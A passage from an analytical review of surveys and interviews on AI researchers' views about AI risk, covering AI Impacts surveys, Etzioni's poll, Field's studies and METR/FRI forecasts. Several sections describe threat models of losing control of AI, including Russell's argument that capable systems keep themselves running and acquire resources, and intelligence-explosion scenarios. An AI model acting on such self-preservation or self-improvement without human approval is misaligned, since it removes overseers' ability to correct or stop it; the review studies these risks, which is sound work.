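Their evidence of worry was weaker than their headline suggested. They noted that more than half of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined. But with 29 respondents, "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. One of the two outcomes, "on balance bad", could also mean lasting unemployment or the misuse of AI by governments, neither of which requires a machine to escape human control. This group gave existential catastrophe an average probability of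 8 per cent. That is high for the end of humanity, but it doesn't show that most leading researchers were worried about it.

Etzioni was reacting to headlines such as Newsweek's "Artificial Intelligence Is Coming, and It Could Wipe Us Out", and his poll answered them fairly well in one respect, since the fellows clearly did not expect superintelligence soon. He acknowledged that surveys are very sensitive to wording and listed the risk of superintelligence among valid concerns about AI. In a response to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as "unique data" but did not address the difference between when superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

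### Scott Alexander's list

Alexander had taken up the same dispute in May 2015, before Etzioni's poll. Several articles had contrasted worried outsiders with calm AI researchers. For example, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam noted that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted researchers who were unconcerned.

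Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex by listing ten living researchers, along with Good and the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The list included Russell, McAllester from the 2009 panel, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Legg had predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that its risks would start to matter in practice after that. Sutton had said that future AIs "will not be under our control".

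The list disproved the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but it could not show how many were, because Alexander, like the journalists, chose people for their statements. He also included anyone prominent who had spoken strongly about either a near-term singularity or extreme risk, so a person could be on the list without being concerned about risk. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

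Alexander mainly argued that the two camps were closer than the articles suggested. He thought they disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. His best evidence came from Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, researchers should think about it and design precautions, though there was "quite a bit of time". Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel, took much the same view.

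### How the thesis fares against the polls

The polls mostly support Alexander on dates. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. Russell's answer to Etzioni fits the same pattern. The AGI group is a partial exception because it expected HLMI earliest and gave the highest probability of existential catastrophe, although group averages can't show whether the same individuals held both views.

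The polls suggest that not all researchers accepted the risk. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni polled thought superintelligence would never come, and so saw no such danger. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the AGI group's average probability of catastrophe was four times that of the Greek researchers. Etzioni told GeekWire in 2016 that the existential risk was "improbable and hundreds of years in the future". According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems.

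Neither poll included a question about when to start work, so they didn't test the core of Alexander's thesis. He also made the camps look closer by saying that both wanted "a couple of bright people" working on preliminary problems. Muehlhauser wanted much more than that. He wanted to begin early because he thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, not because he expected HLMI soon.

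Alexander suspected that the remaining disagreement depended mostly on whether people expected a hard takeoff, which would leave no time to prepare once it began. The most-cited authors' median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of takeoff within two years fits this explanation, since people who think a sudden jump unlikely have less reason to hurry. But if Muehlhauser was right that the preparation takes several decades, even a thirty-year takeoff might not leave enough time for researchers who wait until HLMI exists to begin.

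Etzioni later proposed waiting for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum summary of his argument, lists fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among them. He thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation.

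## Surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom drew much of their sample from conferences they had helped to run, and Etzioni asked only one question. AI Impacts tried to avoid both problems by writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their views, and asking separately about AI timelines, takeoff, danger and safety research. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and kept most of the questions the same. The answers are the best record of what ordinary AI researchers thought in those years, although more than three-quarters of those invited did not reply.

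### Whom AI Impacts asked

The first two surveys went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, which brought in people from other parts of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reported the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the third.

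| Survey | People invited | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS or ICML in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

In 2023 the team first ran a small trial, offering $50 to one random group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone. The change of venues seems to have mattered little, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 survey held opinions very similar to those of the other respondents.

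### How the random assignment worked

To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, so nobody answered all of them. In 2023, for example, a respondent saw at most one of the three questions about takeoff, and each of those questions got about 300 answers. Each question's respondents were a fair but small sample of everyone who replied. With 300 answers, a result near 50 per cent could be off by about six points by chance, so small changes from one survey to the next mean little.

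AI Impacts also gave different people different versions of the same question. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The two versions should produce the same date, but the average curve reached a 50 per cent chance of HLMI after 17 years for the first version and 34 years for the second.

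The difference was even larger when AI Impacts asked some people about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, its definition of HLMI, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. People who have just thought about specific jobs, such as surgery, may see more obstacles.

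A change of wording can move the forecast by 69 years, so the forecast does not deserve much weight. Changes between surveys are more informative, because each version of the question kept its wording from year to year.

### What respondents thought about takeoff

For one of the takeoff questions, respondents chose one of five bands for the chance that an argument was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The table shows the share of respondents who chose each band. The 2023 figures here and in later tables come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

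| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

Between 29 and 53 per cent of researchers in the 2023 survey gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least an even chance of being right. The share can't be pinned down further because the "about even" band starts at 41 per cent, so the 53 per cent in the top three bands may include people who put the chance below 50 per cent. Writing about the 2016 survey on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander split the middle band in half and estimated that about 40 per cent of researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong. The same method gives 41 per cent for 2023.

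Even the corrected figure does not measure how many respondents expected an explosion. The argument is about what *could* happen once AI does nearly all research, so a respondent could accept it and still doubt that it would happen. Tenfold progress within five years could also occur without a hard takeoff.

The other two questions were closer to predictions. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and gave probabilities for what would follow within two years and within thirty. The figures below are median probabilities, not shares of respondents.

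| Median probability, assuming HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (e.g. tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The median of 10 per cent for vastly superhuman AI within two years matches Müller and Bostrom's overall result and is twice the figure for their most-cited authors. In 2016, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

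As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the two-year figure probably overstates belief in a hard takeoff. One reason is that AI Impacts defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that matched people at everything for a thousandth of the cost would qualify, even if it was no more capable than the first HLMI.

Alexander found it odd that so many researchers accepted the explosion argument but gave superhuman AI within two years only a 10 per cent chance. He wondered whether they thought the argument was sound but still did not expect an explosion, or did not know what the term meant. The wording may be enough to explain the answers, because one question was about what could happen within five years and the other was about what would happen within two.

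The takeoff answers barely changed in seven years, although the expected date of HLMI moved much closer. Respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the second and third surveys, and many researchers seem to have concluded that HLMI was closer without changing their minds about what would follow it. That is reasonable up to a point, since a chatbot in 2023 was much better evidence of how soon machines would match people than of how fast they would improve afterwards. But opinion on takeoff may have changed more than the medians show, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can stay at exactly 10 or 20 per cent while the answers around it change.

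Many respondents also thought that AI would take a very long time to automate AI research. In 2016 they estimated that machines could do a surgeon's job in roughly 30 to 45 years, but an AI researcher's job only in 80 to 125, depending on where the respondents had studied. This belief doesn't directly affect the takeoff questions, which are conditional on HLMI, but it does make an intelligence explosion seem like a distant problem.

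### What they thought about alignment

AI Impacts asked about the alignment problem by quoting Stuart Russell, who had challenged Etzioni's poll. Russell argues that the danger comes from a machine making good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, and that this doesn't require consciousness. He adds that the machine's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to specify, and that a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it finish its task.

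Russell also argues from mathematics that a system optimising over many variables will often push some of them to extreme values if its objective leaves them out. As he puts it, "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, if a company tells an AI system to minimise a factory's costs and leaves pollution out of the objective, the system will accept a great deal more pollution to save a small amount of money.

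Respondents rated how important the problem was and, compared with other problems in AI, how hard it was and how valuable it was to work on "today". In a separate question, they said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it already did.

| Share of respondents | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very important or among the field's most important problems | 39% | 58% | 54% |
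| Alignment is among the field's most important problems | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Alignment is harder or much harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Work on it now is more or much more valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Work on it now is as valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Work on it now is less or much less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Society should give safety research more or much more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

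Some of the 2016 figures on AI Impacts' later pages differ from those in the original paper by a point or so, but the pattern is the same. In 2017 Alexander guessed that support for giving safety research more priority might pass 50 per cent in the next survey, and it easily did. Support for slowing AI down was much weaker. Asked in 2023 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent of respondents chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one.

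### Why an important problem might not seem worth working on

In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought that Russell's argument pointed at a problem of at least moderate importance, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. At least a third therefore held both opinions. By 2023 the answers to the two questions were closer together, but at least 23 per cent still called the problem very important and did not rate it as more valuable to work on than other problems.

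Part of this gap comes from how AI Impacts asked the questions. A researcher can call any number of problems very important, but cannot rate most of them more valuable than the rest. Only one of the answers on importance, "among the most important problems in the field", involves a comparison. In 2023, 13 per cent chose it, fewer than the 31 per cent who thought work on alignment more valuable than other work. The 2023 answers are therefore fairly consistent, with most respondents considering alignment a serious problem in a field that has many. The 2016 answers are harder to explain this way, because so many people rated the work below average.

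Alexander's charitable explanation was that researchers in 2016 may have thought alignment could become a major problem but saw little point in working on it yet. Someone who thought HLMI was 45 years away might expect later researchers to know much more about the systems they had to make safe. This probably explains some of the gap, but beliefs about dates cannot explain all of it. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI moved by only a year, yet the share who considered the work less valuable fell by 23 points. Perhaps more researchers had by then heard of concrete problems they could work on.

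Respondents came to see alignment as harder and as more worth working on at the same time, which counts against another possible reason, the difficulty of the problem. A sensible researcher would work on something else if a problem were so hard that an extra year of work achieved very little, but then alignment should have seemed less worth working on as it came to seem harder.

Researchers may also have wanted other people to do the work. The question about priority concerned society as a whole, and its definition of safety research was broad enough to include policy research and making algorithms easier to interpret. A respondent could want more of this research and still think their own field had more important problems to work on than Russell's. Respondents could also easily support "more" of something that received very little. In 2023 many were more worried about nearer harms. 86 per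 cent thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 55 per cent attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, also offered the less flattering explanation that AI researchers might accept each step of the argument for concern without becoming concerned. He compared this to the way many people agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries because stopping would take a lot of work and make them look odd. He multiplied the shares of researchers who accepted three of the steps and guessed that about 14 per cent accepted all three, while only 5 per cent called alignment one of the field's most important problems.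 The multiplication assumes that the three beliefs are unrelated, which he admitted he could not check.

Only 11 per cent of respondents called alignment "not a real problem" in 2016, and 5 per cent did in 2023, so disbelief in the problem cannot explain why researchers neglected it. The published percentages are not enough to establish which other explanation is right.

### The chance of human extinction

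The surveys are best known for one number, a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, which AI Impacts got by asking about disaster in several ways. Everyone who reached the question on the long-run effects of HLMI divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 per cent in all three surveys. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

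| Outcome | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 16% | 1,321 |
| The same within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14% | 655 |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 10% | 19% | 661 |

The last row is inconsistent with the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the median happened to lie near the divide between 5 and 10 per cent. That was plausible when only about 150 people had answered each version, but became less so in 2023, when the same difference appeared in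 much larger samples and in the means as well. Psychologists have long known that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it, and this may be an example.

Some well-known commentators turned these results into the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin criticised Max Tegmark, Yuval Noah Harari and others for repeating it. The 2022 survey is weak support for the claim, since only 162 people answered the question with the 10 per cent median. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the question, so "half" is accurate only for the question with the highest figure. None of the questions was solely about human extinction, and Grace has acknowledged that it is unclear how much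 of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for other terrible outcomes.

In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

### The dispute over the method

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president and a member of the 2009 panel, declined an invitation in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted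 careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses about how much to worry.

Dietterich's objection applies fully to the takeoff questions and to the question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 10 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 50 per cent chance of being disastrous if it does, would answer 50 per cent to a question that assumes it exists, although their overall estimate of the danger is 5 per cent. But the direct questions about extinction did not assume that HLMI would exist, and their medians were as high or higher, so the assumption did not produce the surveys' 5 per cent figure. His other complaint is harder to answer, because AI Impacts did not ask respondents to justify their numbers, and few are likely to have analysed the risk before answering.

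Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Grace replied to the critics that it was worth doing at least one survey on whether most AI researchers see an existential risk, and that this did not exclude other concerns.

There is some evidence that such estimates are unstable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace doubts that something similar explains the 5 per cent. She argues that people who mean one in a million and feel obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. This is a good reply to the suggestion that respondents rounded up, but a weaker one to the suggestion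 that they had no settled opinion to begin with.

The criticism that could change the results most is about the people who did not reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

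Grace had been frank about the problem from the start. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017), she wrote that nearly four times as many researchers had not answered as had, and that their views were unknown. She answered her critics at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Her main replies were these:

- The invitation did not mention risk, so few people could have decided to answer because of it.
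- About 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end, and on average 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. Unconcerned people evidently did not leave when extinction came up.
- People who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent on the extinction questions.

The last reply is the most persuasive, because someone who can barely remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to fill in a survey to promote a view of it. It shows that campaigners did not produce the median, though it cannot rule out subtler differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

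Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to take part. Those with at least 1,000 citations answered at 69 per cent of the average rate. But they were about as worried as everyone else; 59 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Among people with more than twenty years in their field, the figure was 48 per cent. Researchers in industry answered at only 61 per cent of the average rate, which matters more for judging what people at frontier companies thought.

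Roughly 1,560 published AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Even in the unrealistic case that everyone who did not answer would have put it at zero, these respondents would make up about 8 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted. The survey is evidence that *most* researchers agreed with them only if the 85 per cent who did not answer are reasonably similar to those who did.

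Some critics also objected that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replied that such research is easy to fund, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a fair defence of the survey answers, but funders could still influence which questions researchers study, which is closer to Dietterich's complaint.

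### Does knowing more about safety make researchers worry more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested another explanation for the lack of urgency: that many AI researchers had never come across the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds came from academics and about a tenth from safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a research fellowship in Cambridge.

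He asked how well respondents knew four ideas from mainstream machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. This is essentially the second half of Russell's argument. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

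People who knew the safety ideas better tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

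Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried read more about safety. The makeup of the sample could also produce it. Safety researchers know their field's vocabulary and mostly think its subject matters, so including ten of them among a hundred other people would create a link between knowledge and concern even if there were none among the others.

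Field also ran an experiment to test whether information changes minds. He gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, including one by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on opinion. A few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But it doesn't support the hope that researchers would take precautions if someone simply explained the problem to them.

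His respondents' answers showed a gap similar to the one in the AI Impacts surveys. While 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 42 per cent agreed that human-surpassing AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19 per cent must have agreed with both.

### No results since 2023

AI Impacts ran its survey a fourth time in 2024. In October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts does not seem to have published them since. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023 and do not show what AI researchers think in late 2026.

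Opinion can change quickly. In the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved 13 years closer, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The takeoff medians didn't change between those two surveys, but nobody knows whether they have changed since. The 2023 respondents also had to imagine the feedback loop they were judging. Now that AI leads part of the research at Anthropic, people answering the same questions could draw on some experience of how such a loop begins.

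## Interviews and forecasts on automated AI research, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 OpenAI planned to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. That August and September, Severin Field, who had also surveyed researchers' knowledge of safety ideas, and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about what automating AI research might lead to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the interviewees' reasons for their views in more detail than the surveys of conference authors could.

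### How Field and colleagues chose their researchers

They invited 182 people, and 25 (14 per cent) agreed. Seven had written papers found by searching for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement". Eight had taken part in conference workshops on related subjects, such as self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits.

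Most people found in these ways had already thought about automated AI research or knew someone who had. Field and colleagues probably widened the range of opinion by asking participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but the shares below are still not estimates of what AI researchers in general believe.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field and colleagues asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They kept this definition broad to avoid leading participants, but it could cover anything from a good coding assistant to a system that does AI research without humans. Early on, they also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year, and described it to anyone who had not read it. Participants therefore had a dramatic example in mind before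 the questions about risk.

Field read the transcripts and grouped recurring ideas into themes. For the charts, the team gave anonymised transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to classify each person's position. No second person coded the interviews independently, so nobody knows how far the counts depend on one reader's judgement. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. In the detailed results, only half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected this, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

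### Concern and doubt in the same interviews

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse by improving all of AI's capabilities at once. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or regulate it. In six, they worried that power would become concentrated in whichever company or country automated AI research first.

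Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 voiced technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 of those 16 must also have ranked automated research among the worst risks. These views are compatible, because a company that automated its research might gain a dangerous lead over its rivals and regulators even if progress never became explosive.

Participants mentioned a shortage of computing power in 11 interviews and a shortage of data in five. Some also doubted AI's research judgement. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could already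 produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was discarding the bad ones.

If people spend a fifth of a project choosing what to try, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes at most five times as fast. That would be a huge speedup, but it would happen only once. An intelligence explosion requires AI to do the choosing too. One company researcher thought the threshold was a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had lacked until recently. The researcher argued that once models passed this threshold, human time would stop limiting progress.

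Despite these doubts, 17 people described much the same path, from AI that is good at coding to AI that does machine-learning research and finally runs whole projects. One company researcher estimated that by spring 2027 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Reaching that point would take five more doublings in the length of the tasks AI could complete, which seemed to be doubling about every four months.

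Participants disagreed about whether outsiders would see this happen. People in twelve interviews argued that releasing such a system would help competitors, and people in ten argued that computing power would be too scarce to share with customers. A former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make it foolish to rent out. But people in ten interviews expected financial pressure to force a release. A start-up founder said companies had to raise about $20 billion more every year and needed growing revenue to do it. Companies could also sell weaker versions and keep the best for themselves.

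### Companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would take a new idea to overcome. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement, encouraged by the company's leaders, whereas academics often said they had given it little thought.

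Company researchers attributed their view to having watched AI improve from the inside. A former employee recalled that every couple of years people had argued that a slowdown was imminent, and that the arguments had all turned out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Some company researchers also acknowledged that firm believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so the view would be common there even if nothing they saw inside was persuasive.

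The academics described a culture of scepticism. AI has a long history of broken promises, and peer review rewards people for finding faults. A professor said that anyone who doesn't criticise appears not to know enough. A doctoral student said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One person also mentioned fear of losing funding, but they worked at a company and were describing academics second-hand.

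All these explanations could be true at once, and they can't be separated with 25 interviews. Investor incentives probably explain public statements better than they explain what people say anonymously, particularly when those people call their own employer's goal a severe risk. Former employees offer a rough test, since they had the same experience and have less to gain from exaggerating. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them, and people who leave a company may already have doubted its direction. Experience can also mislead, as it did the 2009 Asilomar panel, whose members had watched decades of disappointing progress from the inside and extrapolated badly from it.

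The division was not strict. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible, with no single day when someone suddenly gets self-improvement to work. A professor from China said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications. Some European participants described similar scepticism. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes a comparable split among observers, some of whom see full automation approaching while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

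### Red lines or transparency

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. For example, an international meeting of scientists in Beijing proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The study's participants were split over whether such limits would work.

Their main objection was that a limit precise enough to enforce tends to miss the danger. A government could ban models above a certain benchmark score, but a dangerous system might score below it and a harmless one above it. A ban on "self-improvement" is closer to the worry, but it might also cover an AI that makes ordinary software run slightly faster. Participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. They also worried that a limit would come too early and block useful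 work, or come too late to help. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable defence of red lines, because a company under pressure can argue its way around a flexible rule more easily than a crude one.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research and more information for outsiders about its internal systems. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured this approach, but in the results only five people clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Transparency is easier to support because it doesn't require anyone to stop. It helps only if someone can act on what a company reports, and in a hard takeoff there might be little time to do so.

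### A pilot forecast of rapid acceleration

The interviewees rarely gave probabilities. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a small pilot survey that asked for them. They surveyed eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments on world events. Five of the eight experts had an advanced degree in a relevant field or had done machine-learning research. The other three counted as experts because of their experience forecasting AI.

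The main question concerned "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to get the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Forecasters gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR called this a threefold acceleration, but the resulting growth is much more than three times as large. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

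The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. METR then asked both groups to assume that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' rose only to 20.5 per cent. METR concluded that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians did converge, but it is odd that the experts' median barely changed in response to what should have been striking news. Perhaps the experts already expected it. With eight people, the small change could also be an accident of which forecasts fell in the middle.

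They reacted more strongly to another hypothetical result. The pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A threefold acceleration falls well short of most descriptions of a hard takeoff, so a forecaster could think that acceleration fairly likely and still think a hard takeoff very unlikely.

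The groups disagreed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Asking both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally thought rapid acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent this.

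In 2015 Scott Alexander suspected that disagreements about AI risk depended mostly on whether people expected a hard takeoff. METR's pilot is slight evidence against this, because its forecasters still disagreed enormously when they assumed the same acceleration. But the pilot had only 18 forecasters, their answers to several questions differed by factors of thousands or more, and METR treated the results as no more than suggestive.

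### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, FRI started a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, along with members of the public. Because FRI goes back to the same people, it can see whether they change their minds and, eventually, who was right.

One of its first results was misleading. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI would do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, originally reported the average answer for this scenario, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid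 progress by 2030, although FRI had not asked experts for that probability.

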